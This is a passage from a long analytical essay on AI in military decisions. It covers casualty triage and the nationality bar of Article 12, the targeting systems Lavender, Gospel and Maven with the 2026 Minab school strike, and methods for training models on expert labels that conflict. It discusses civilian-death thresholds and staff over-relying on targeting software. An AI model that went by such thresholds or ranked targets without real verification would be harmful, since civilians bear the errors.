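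This rules out one reason for giving B the seat, but a medic may still be allowed to send him for another. Some of the four medics who would send B want to help a comrade. Others want to reduce the chance of losing both casualties. Lawyers could argue over whether that is an "urgent medical" reason, but these medics would still send the same man if the two casualties exchanged uniforms.

The phrase "urgent medical reasons" also leaves room for medical disagreement. Suppose a third casualty, C, has a 5% chance of survival without the seat and 15% with it. C is in far more danger than B, but the seat would raise B's chance of survival by 35 percentage points and C's by only 10. A medic who takes urgency to mean danger might send C, while one who takes it to mean how much a patient loses by waiting might send B. Ordinary triage, with its expectant category, fits the second reading better.

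It is less clear whether age is a medical criterion. Persad and colleagues argue that a complete life is a health outcome, which would make age medically relevant. Their critics call age a non-medical criterion. If the critics are right, a medic who follows Article 12 can't use the complete lives system.

### Penicillin in 1943

Armies have sometimes ranked patients by how soon they could fight again. In *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics*, Howie (1979) describes one such decision first-hand. In May 1943 he was a junior official in the British War Office's pathology department. The Allies were preparing to invade Sicily, and several soldiers who were to lead the assault had caught a form of gonorrhoea that resisted the usual drugs. Penicillin would almost certainly cure them quickly, but the army had very little of it.

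Howard Florey, one of the scientists who had developed penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns opposed using it to treat gonorrhoea. They were studying how well it worked on war wounds, and gonorrhoea cases would teach them nothing new. They also warned that there would be a scandal when relatives of the wounded asked members of parliament why brave men had gone without the drug while "scallywags" received it.

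Howie's superior, General Leo Poole, sent the question to Downing Street. The file came back about a week later with many comments and no clear decision. But someone had written in green ink in the margin that the drug must not be wasted and must go "to the best military advantage". War Office staff took green ink as a sign that Winston Churchill had written the note. Poole decided that the assault troops in Algiers should get the penicillin, and told Florey and Cairns of his decision without quoting the note.

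Howie wrote this from memory 36 years later, without the file, so the exact words may be wrong. If his account is right, the officials agreed on the goal but still had to interpret it. Poole thought getting trained troops back quickly would give the best military advantage. Florey and Cairns could have replied that learning how to treat wounds before a larger invasion would give a greater one. Florey told Howie in 1966 that Poole had been right.

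American figures give an idea of what an army could gain. According to *Venereal Disease and Treatment during WW2*, a case of gonorrhoea required 30 days in hospital in late 1943 and an average of five by mid-1944, after treatment had improved. Saving 25 days per case would return 2,500 days of service for every 100 men cured. The loss to the wounded is harder to estimate. In May 1943, the Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943) described penicillin as already saving American soldiers who might otherwise have died, but the British researchers still did not know how best to use it on burns, head wounds or gas gangrene.

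The United States made a similar choice on a larger scale. Persad and colleagues report that an expert committee gave penicillin to soldiers before civilians, and that its criteria were how well the drug was expected to work and how quickly the patient could return to duty.

Poole made his decision before the 1949 Convention existed. Today, Article 12 would bar a doctor with one dose and two soldiers from choosing the one with gonorrhoea on the grounds that he would return to the line sooner. A defender of Poole's decision might say that he was dividing a supply of drugs between uses, and that Article 12 governs only the order in which doctors treat the patients in front of them. That distinction makes little difference to a wounded man who goes without penicillin as a result.

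### Whether medics may put comrades first

Article 12 settles the legal question of nationality, but some ethicists think medics have a moral reason to favour their own side. Michael Gross, who writes on military medical ethics, has argued that the ties between members of an army create special duties of care. Most people accept such duties in other relationships, and Parfit agrees that parents ought to put their own children first.

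Taurek gives an example that seems to support this side. An army doctor has a little of the drug left. Five soldiers from her own army need it, and so does a friend of hers from another country. Taurek thinks her preference for her friend does not cancel her duty to the soldiers. But in this example her professional role overrides her affection, and the same reasoning can count against favouring a comrade if her role also includes a duty to prisoners.

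The case for including prisoners starts with the fact that their captors have cut them off from their own medics, whereas a parent who saves his own child hasn't stopped the other child's parents from helping. That difference may be why the law, in the ICRC's summary, puts the duty of care on the side that has the wounded person in its power.

More people would also die if both armies favored their own wounded. Suppose each army has one evacuation seat and two casualties, a prisoner whose chance of survival would rise by 50 percentage points if evacuated and a comrade whose chance would rise by 35. If both armies send the comrade, the expected number of survivors is 2.50 out of four. If both send the prisoner, it is 2.80. A supporter of partiality could answer that soldiers take more risks when they trust their medics to put them first, and that this trust has military value. That may be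 true, but Article 12 excludes arguments based on military usefulness.

Even medics who accept the rule may find it painful to follow. In *War and Technology*, French describes medics as having two loyalties, as soldiers and as carers, which can lead to moral injury, a loss of confidence in their own or others' ability to act justly. French doubts that handing the choice to software would spare them this, because a medic who disagrees with the software could still feel guilty for not overriding it.

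### What a model should not learn from medics

Developers who train a triage model on medics' answers may therefore teach it preferences that the law excludes. Suppose that, of the four medics who chose B, two did so out of comradeship and two to avoid losing both casualties. Their answers carry the same label, so the developers can't tell from the labels which to remove. If they keep all four, the model may learn to favour the medics' own side, but discarding all four would also remove two answers that may be lawful.

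They could ask the medics for their reasons, though people don't always know or admit them. Or they could present each case twice, with the uniforms exchanged. A medic who switches from B to A when A becomes the comrade is responding to the uniform. Developers can run the same test on a finished model with thousands of paired cases. The test would still miss a model that had learned to recognise the enemy by other clues, such as the type of body armour or the language in the medical notes, so developers would have to exchange those too.

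A developer might also measure how strongly experts favour their own unit and reproduce that tendency in an AI system, as DARPA's programme has considered doing. Experts differ in how strongly they do this, but that does not make every degree of favouritism acceptable.

However, people still dispute what the law covers and what it requires. Article 12 refers to the order of treatment, and an army might claim that a place on a helicopter is transport and so falls outside the rule. Armies also write medical rules of eligibility, which determine who may enter their hospitals, so an army can treat all its patients in strict order of medical urgency and still turn many people away. The Centre for Military Ethics lists several treaty provisions that bear on these eligibility rules.

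The ICRC publishes commentaries on the Conventions to help with such questions. Its *Updated Commentary on the First Geneva Convention on Wounded and Sick* covers the standard of care owed to the wounded and how to collect them when an army has no troops on the ground. Lawyers contest some of its readings. For example, *A Critique of the ICRC's Updated Commentary to the First Geneva Convention* (Mull, 2017) disputes its treatment of armed medics and when they lose their protection.

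These disputes make borderline cases hard to label, but they do much less to justify a medic who has both men in front of her and prefers B only because of his nationality. Developers can treat that preference as an error without deciding whether the patient in greater danger or the one who would benefit more should come first.

### A score fixed in advance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American crisis plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, to rank patients in case ventilators ran short. Doctors give a patient from 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. A higher total means more severe organ failure. Intensive-care specialists designed the score in the 1990s to describe how ill patients were, but the crisis plans used it to predict who would survive and generally gave higher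 priority to patients with lower scores.

With a fixed score, the doctor at the bedside doesn't have to invent a rule and can't favour a patient she likes. But the score is only as fair as its predictions are accurate. Many COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator had severe lung damage but much less damage to other organs, so patients with different chances of survival could have similar scores.

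The kidney points raised a different problem. Doctors assign them partly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Suppose two patients each have a 70% chance of surviving on a ventilator, and each scores 4 for the lungs. One has had stable kidney disease for years, and his creatinine adds 3 points. If a plan gives top priority to totals below 6, his total of 7 puts him in a lower group than the other patient, although their chances are the same. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so this error would affect Black patients more often.

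French argues that it would be wrong to deploy a triage system that consistently underestimates the survival chances of one race or gender, even if it made fewer mistakes overall than human medics. A planner could respond by counting only recent kidney damage. She could also adjust the predictions separately for each racial group. This might make them more accurate, but it would make race a factor in deciding who gets a ventilator.

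Disability-rights groups objected to other parts of the plans, including rules that gave lower priority to people with a shorter long-term life expectancy. Several states, including Tennessee and Utah, revised their plans in 2020 after complaints to the federal government. That dispute was about whether life-years should count at all, so better predictions could not have settled it.

### Fair process and its limits under fire

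People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on a fair way to choose one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a well-known process called accountability for reasonableness. It requires organisations that ration care to publish their decisions and reasons. The reasons must be ones that people looking for fair terms could accept as relevant. Patients must be able to challenge a decision, and the organisation must be willing to revise it. Someone must also enforce these conditions.

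Persad and colleagues set similar requirements for legitimacy and add that a system should resist corruption. They note that some American transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs sooner. They also suspect that some points systems are too difficult for the public to understand. A triage model whose rankings nobody can explain would also be too difficult for the public to understand.

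Wartime penicillin rationing would have failed most of these tests. Poole did not let the scientists who had challenged him see the wording of the note. In the United States, according to *Penicillin and the American Public*, the officials in charge deliberately limited what people knew about the drug. One of them thought it cruel to raise the hopes of civilians who could not have it.

Fair procedure is not enough to make a rule just, as Persad and colleagues point out. An army could consult widely, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and still adopt a rule that prisoners are treated last, which would be both unjust and unlawful.

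Nobody can appeal a triage decision while a helicopter waits under fire. An army can debate its triage rules before deployment, train medics in them and review their decisions afterwards. The review may improve the rules for later casualties, but it comes too late for the person who did not get a seat. Prisoners the army has not yet captured cannot take part in the earlier debate as its own soldiers can, so their protection has to come from rules the army is not free to change, such as Article 12.

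## Whom to strike: contested labels and the weighing of civilian deaths

Targeting also has rules that an army is not free to change. Distinction and proportionality require an attacker to decide before a strike whether the person or object is a lawful target and, if so, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. People tend to merge these two questions when they ask how accurate a targeting system is. A system can have an error rate only on the first question, and only after someone has settled who counts as a lawful target.

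### One model, two error rates

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army uses a model to search a population of one million for the 30,000 members of an armed group. The model flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That makes 27,000 members and 9,700 others, or 36,700 people in all. The model classifies 98.7% of the population correctly, yet only 74% of the people it flags belong to the group. Non-members outnumber members by more than thirty to one, so even a 1% error rate among them means thousands of people are wrongly flagged.

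Suppose 5,000 of the 27,000 are police officers or administrators in a government the group runs. The army's lawyers count them as members whom the army may attack. Other lawyers read the law more strictly and count them as civilians.

| Reading of the law | People flagged | Lawful targets among them | Civilians among them | Share who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36,700 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
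| Strict | 36,700 | 22,000 | 14,700 | 60% |

Both rows use the same model and the same list. Better surveillance would not show which row is right, because the two groups of lawyers can agree about what each of the 5,000 people does all day and still disagree.

Lawyers disagree about which people connected to an armed group may be attacked. The ICRC's 2009 guidance treats someone as a member of the group, for the purpose of attack, only if their continuing function is to take a direct part in the fighting, so the group's clerks and fundraisers remain civilians. The US Department of Defense takes a broader view, under which being part of a hostile armed group can be enough. In December 2008, Israel bombed police stations in Gaza and argued that the police were part of Hamas's forces. A UN mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded that the police were a civilian agency,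 though some officers also belonged to armed groups.

Developers take a side in this dispute when they label their training data. If they label police officers as members, the model will flag more people whose phone records resemble a police officer's, perhaps including other public employees. If the army then tests the model with the same definition, every police officer on the list counts as a success. The test result would be 74%, with no sign that it would be 60% under the definition other lawyers use.

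Even an agreed definition leaves open how sure an attacker must be. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of civilians that neither Israel nor the United States has ratified, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no percentage. If the army attacked everyone on its list, about one attack in four would be aimed at someone outside the group, even under its own lawyers' reading. The army could reply that a name on the list only starts an inquiry, which is a good answer if the inquiry takes place.

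### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known systems of this kind are the Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people thought to belong to the enemy and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Journalists describe Lavender as a database that uses AI to link individual men to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

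Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 Magazine and Local Call, and the outlets shared their testimony with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The military checked a sample of the list, put its accuracy at 90% and approved sweeping use of the system to recommend targets. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

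A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees to be militants.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It called some of the claims baseless and said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

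These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over how analysts reviewed its output, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst can break a directive or meet it only on paper with a 20-second review. Six officers' accounts cannot establish how common this was, and no outside body has tested Lavender or published its training data.

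If the 90% figure held across a list of 37,000, 3,700 men would be wrongly listed. The other 33,300 may not all have been lawful targets either, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. If the source is right about the training labels, and the checkers used the same loose term, some of the men they counted as correctly listed were rescue workers or ministry staff.

The reviews were short partly because the list was long. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, which one analyst could finish in 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, they take more than 12,000 hours. One officer defended the short reviews, saying that in wartime it isn't worth the time and manpower to check every junior militant, so one accepts the software's margin of error. He treated a target's low rank as a reason to check less, but a militant's rank doesn't affect how likely the software is to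 have mistaken a civilian for him.

The best evidence about the Gospel concerns its speed. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said the targeting division that uses it produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war with Hamas, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously. About half of the new targets were attacked. The military said the division had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November 2023.

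A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they had examined and rejected. Without rejected cases, developers have little data for training a model to recognize mistaken targets or for counting its false alarms. The institute's vice president said he hoped the military had since corrected the problem.

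### Lives and advantage have no common unit

Suppose analysts have found a rocket launcher in the yard of an apartment building, and everyone agrees that it is a military objective. Software estimates that destroying it would kill four civilians. The commander has to decide whether those deaths would be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the launcher.

Analysts can later check the estimate of four civilian deaths against the number of people who died. They have no comparable check for the advantage, which may consist of time gained, a safer road or a disrupted enemy plan. A planner could try to convert it into lives by estimating, for example, that the launcher would otherwise kill three soldiers. But she must still decide whether a soldier's life counts for as much as a civilian's and how far into the future to count. Even if she settles on three soldiers against four civilians,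 comparing the numbers does not decide the matter, because the test is whether the harm is excessive and the rule sets no ratio at which it becomes so.

"Expected" harm is open to interpretation too. Suppose one strike on the launcher is certain to kill four civilians, while a night strike has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of hitting a full shelter and killing 40. The average is four in both cases. A commander who looks only at averages will see no difference between them, while another may refuse to risk a massacre. Software that shows only the average imposes the first approach, because it hides the risk that the second commander wants to avoid.

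Lawyers and commanders have not agreed on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so a developer has no agreed labels to train on. This is a problem even if an exact answer exists, and not only if civilian lives and military advantage are incommensurable, as Raz might have said.

### The reasonable military commander

International lawyers have dealt with this mainly by asking what a reasonable person in the commander's position could have decided. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing there. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury, or that commanders with different training and experience would always agree in close cases. It proposed leaving the weighing to the "reasonable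 military commander", and said such commanders would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

The tribunal's judges later used a similar test in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test protects a commander who made a careful decision on evidence that turned out to be wrong, but not one who ignored evidence he had.

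Suppose ten officers each state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept to destroy the launcher, and their answers are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 20. At four expected deaths, five would strike and five would not. At 25, all ten would refuse. A developer could fairly treat a recommendation to strike at 25 expected deaths as an error, but would have no such basis for marking either answer wrong at four.

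The panel's unanimity at 25 also depends on who sits on it. Ten officers from one army have learned the same doctrine, and they might all accept a number that officers elsewhere would find appalling. Critics object that, under the test, the weighing is done by the profession that benefits from a permissive answer. Defenders reply that commanders are the people who understand what a military advantage is worth, and that a court can still find a whole army's practice unreasonable. Courts can seldom do this, because they rarely see what a commander knew or how he weighed it.

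### A limit fixed before the strike

An army can avoid weighing each case by fixing in advance how many civilian deaths a type of target may justify. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 said that, in the first weeks of the Gaza war, the Israeli military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by Lavender. They said it also approved strikes on some senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The military replied that its procedures require it to assess the advantage and expected harm of each strike individually, and that it doesn't carry out strikes when the harm would be excessive.

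A limit on expected civilian deaths can restrict officers or give them permission, depending on how they use it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. Such a threshold sends the hardest cases to someone more senior, and officers must still judge whether strikes below it are proportionate. If they instead treat every strike below the limit as approved, they no longer make that judgement. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians then goes ahead whether the target is a junior operative about to launch an attack or one who is asleep at home and of little importance.

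Fixed limits are quick to apply, treat similar cases alike, and stop an angry or frightened officer from accepting 50 deaths. Software can also enforce them easily. A senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building and shows the result as green, yellow or red. Whoever set the boundaries between those colours made a value judgement in advance, as did whoever set the cut-off score in Airwars' invented attack.

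The choice of weapon can also undermine the weighing of civilian harm against a target's importance. Two of the officers said the military typically used unguided bombs against junior militants, and one explained that nobody wants to waste scarce, expensive bombs on unimportant people. Proportionality permits less civilian harm when the target is less important, but if the officers' account is right, the military typically used less precise bombs against those targets.

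A limit on civilian deaths per strike also hides errors in identifying targets. Suppose the army with the list of 36,700 names attacks people on it at home, and each attack kills the target and five bystanders. Every file would record five civilian deaths for one fighter. But some targets are civilians too. On the broad reading of the law, 100 such attacks kill about 74 fighters and 526 civilians, or 7.1 civilians for each fighter. On the strict reading, they kill 60 fighters and 540 civilians, or 9 for each. Every strike could therefore stay within a limit of five civilian deaths while the campaign killed up to nine civilians for each fighter.

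### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to prepare targets on a large scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and is now used after intelligence is collected and before the later stages of review. It can also suggest targets and help staff choose weapons.

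American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or over 340 a day. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target (Defense One, 2026), but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI could do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

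Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Journalists' accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used it for "target identification", hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it.

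These tasks raise different concerns. Someone can check a summary against the documents, but not a ranking by importance, because ranking involves judging how much each target is worth. A drafted legal justification comes closest to the contested questions, since it has to explain why a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable. A tired officer may also find it easier to sign a fluent draft than to write her own reasons. The Pentagon has not published an account that shows which of these descriptions is right.

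### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In July, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

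The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near theSchool building were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had its own website.

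American targeting records did not reflect the change. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had given Centcom data that labelled the building a military target. Centcom officers used that outdated information to create the coordinates. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

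So the Minab case had a right answer, because the building was a working primary school and no reading of the law makes children in class a lawful target. The wrong label would also have distorted any estimate of civilian harm. Planners who believe a building is a barracks have no reason to count the people inside as civilians, so even perfect judgement about proportionality would not have helped them.

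The contested judgement was how much to check before attacking. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but commanders can disagree about what is feasible when delay may lose them the advantage of surprise. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. They said senior commanders knew of the danger but bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

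Checking each of the 1,000 first-day targets for an hour would have taken 125 people eight hours. That is a lot of work, but the two agencies that supply target intelligence and imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts attached to commands, and the United States chose when the war would start. Someone could probably have looked at a current picture of a fixed building that had been on file for years.

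### How much of the error was the software's

Early accounts mostly did not blame AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have found the school. The military already had software that compares satellite images for changes. Reviewers could have asked for a comparison if they had noticed anything odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

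A targeting error made without AI gives this view some support. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were giving Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. They said staff had entered the school site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other possible targets, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the software, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why personnel expected this. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for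 the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, people failed to correct the record years before the war. The September account adds that some of the staff who might have caught the error believed Maven was checking for it. This resembles automation bias, except that they seem to have trusted Maven to perform a check that nobody had shown it could do.

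If, as CNN's sources indicate, commanders overrode warnings about old intelligence that were already in the system, a missing alert did not cause the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays the CNN report, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Junior staff may have relied on software to raise warnings that senior commanders then dismissed, but the public evidence does not show whether that happened with this building.

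There were also fewer human checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, according to people with direct knowledge, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians around a target. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error. They listed the cuts, the old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the reliance on AI as causes, but did not say how much each contributed.

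Preparing targets faster makes outdated records more dangerous, even if the software never misreads anything. Suppose one record in 200 describes a building that has since become civilian. A staff that prepares 100 targets before a war has about a 39% chance of including at least one such building. A staff that prepares 1,000 is almost certain to include at least one, and will include five on average, unless it also checks ten times as many records. Defense One similarly concluded from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps.

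Maven also identifies objects less accurately than human analysts do, at roughly 60% against 84%, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. That weakness matters for finding a camouflaged tank, but it probably did not matter here, because the Minab building was already on file at a known location, under the wrong name.

Because the question at Minab had a right answer, software might well help prevent a repeat. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. Neither measure would help a commander decide how many deaths a correctly identified target could justify. Either might also encourage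 staff to assume that the software has already checked the target, although they would have better reason to assume this than before.

### What the inquiries have found

The most detailed official finding published so far came in September 2026, when a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from the attack on the base because the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission said American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. In its view, the failure to update the records and confirm the target went beyond negligence and made the attack indiscriminate.

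The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The US State Department rejected the findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of bias. The mission faulted the United States for failing to establish what the building was, and it did not have to resolve any dispute about the value of civilian lives to reach that conclusion.

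The American investigation has produced no public report. Lawmakers said an officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April, and Cooper told Congress in May that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). CNN's sources said that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the standard last stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

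In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had then verified it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg partly answered the first question by saying that the site was among Maven's recommended targets. But their account does not establish whether the software ranked the school highly or merely included it with the rest of the list, or whether Claude processed any of the intelligence about it. It is also not publicly known how long any person looked at the file, what estimate of civilian deaths it contained, or whether anyone carried out the optional vetting meant to check the intelligence's accuracy. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose by itself to attack the school.

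Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials had described the investigation as all but complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was ongoing. The investigation's status matters because a provision in the House's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days from the report's completion to hand it to the Armed Services Committee.

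## Training and scoring a model on conflicting judgements

An up-to-date record would have given the school in Minab the right label, but no record can settle who should get the evacuation seat. Six of ten medics would send A, the enemy prisoner, and four would send B, from their own unit. To train a model on such cases, a developer still has to turn the ten answers into something a loss function can use. Researchers have several methods for this, which differ mainly in whether they treat the four medics as mistaken.

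### Majority vote

Most developers ask several people to label each case and keep the majority's answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this procedure because it overrides the views of minority groups.

There is a good argument for majority voting when a question has a right answer. If each medic independently has a 60% chance of finding it, a panel of nine voting by majority will be right 73% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this kind of result in 1785.

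The same arithmetic is less reassuring when the question has no right answer. If 60% of all the medics in an army favour A, a developer who polls nine of them at random will get a majority for A 73% of the time and for B 27% of the time. The "correct" label can therefore depend on which medics were polled.

With more than two options, the winning answer may not have a majority. In the case where the 34 Swedish ambulance nurses chose everything from green, the least urgent level, to red, a vote would label the patient green, although 22 of them chose a more urgent level.

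*Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* avoids voting by building its test on existing triage protocols, and cites as one reason that the paid online workers who label many ethics tests often disagree. The method works for questions that a protocol answers, provided the protocol is right.

### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable people. It estimates how often each person gives each answer when a particular answer is true. Nobody knows the true answers, so the calculation goes in a loop:

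1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess.
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Someone who is right 90% of the time adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log odds of the answer they choose. Someone who is right 60% of the time adds about 0.4, so one person of the first kind can outvote five of the second.

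This makes sense for a question such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but it assumes that every case has one true answer and that anyone who gives a different one has made an error. Ten medics might judge a hundred cases like the seat, where sometimes the prisoner would gain more and sometimes the comrade. Six usually choose whoever gains more, and four always choose the comrade. Because the four give the same answer in every case, their votes carry no information about the supposed truth, and the calculation ignores them. If the six each match the estimated truth 90% of the time, their votes for A put the odds at 9⁶ to 1, or about 530,000 to 1, so the method treats A as almost certainly correct even though the medics split six to four.

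Ignoring those four medics may be right, since Article 12 forbids the reason for their choice. But the calculation doesn't take the law into account, so if six of the ten always chose the comrade, it would treat the other four as unreliable.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split, as 60% for A and 40% for B. If a model gives A the probability q, its average log loss over the ten medics is

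L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model does best by predicting the actual split. The table gives it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability the model gives to A | Loss if the label is simply A | Loss against the real split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label rewards a model for high confidence even though the medics disagree, while training on the split penalises that confidence heavily. No model given only the case can get its score below 0.67 or match more than 60% of the medics. The table also shows that a model that always predicts 50% scores almost as well as one that predicts the actual split, so developers need many cases to tell the two apart.

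Ten medics are also a small sample. By a standard calculation, their answers are compatible with between about 31% and 83% of the army's medics favouring A. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, advises researchers to account for this uncertainty in the score rather than treat the observed percentages as exact.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement. One task is to predict the distribution of answers, and the other is to predict what a particular person will answer. According to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the organisers scored predicted distributions for yes-or-no questions by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 99% for A would score 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78 on the medics' split, where 0 is perfect. For answers on a scale, they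 used a measure that also counts how far apart the answers are. In triage, such a measure would penalise predicting green instead of red more than predicting orange instead of red. The competition's data concern language, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, so success there is weak evidence that a model could predict disagreement about triage.

A soft label predicts what medics would say, but the software must still choose one patient for the helicopter's only seat. If it always follows the larger share, it sends A every time, just as it would after a majority vote. If it picks at random in proportion to the shares, it sends B four times in ten, and nobody has justified such a lottery. Gordon and colleagues add that a designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why, which a percentage doesn't show.

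### Choosing a jury

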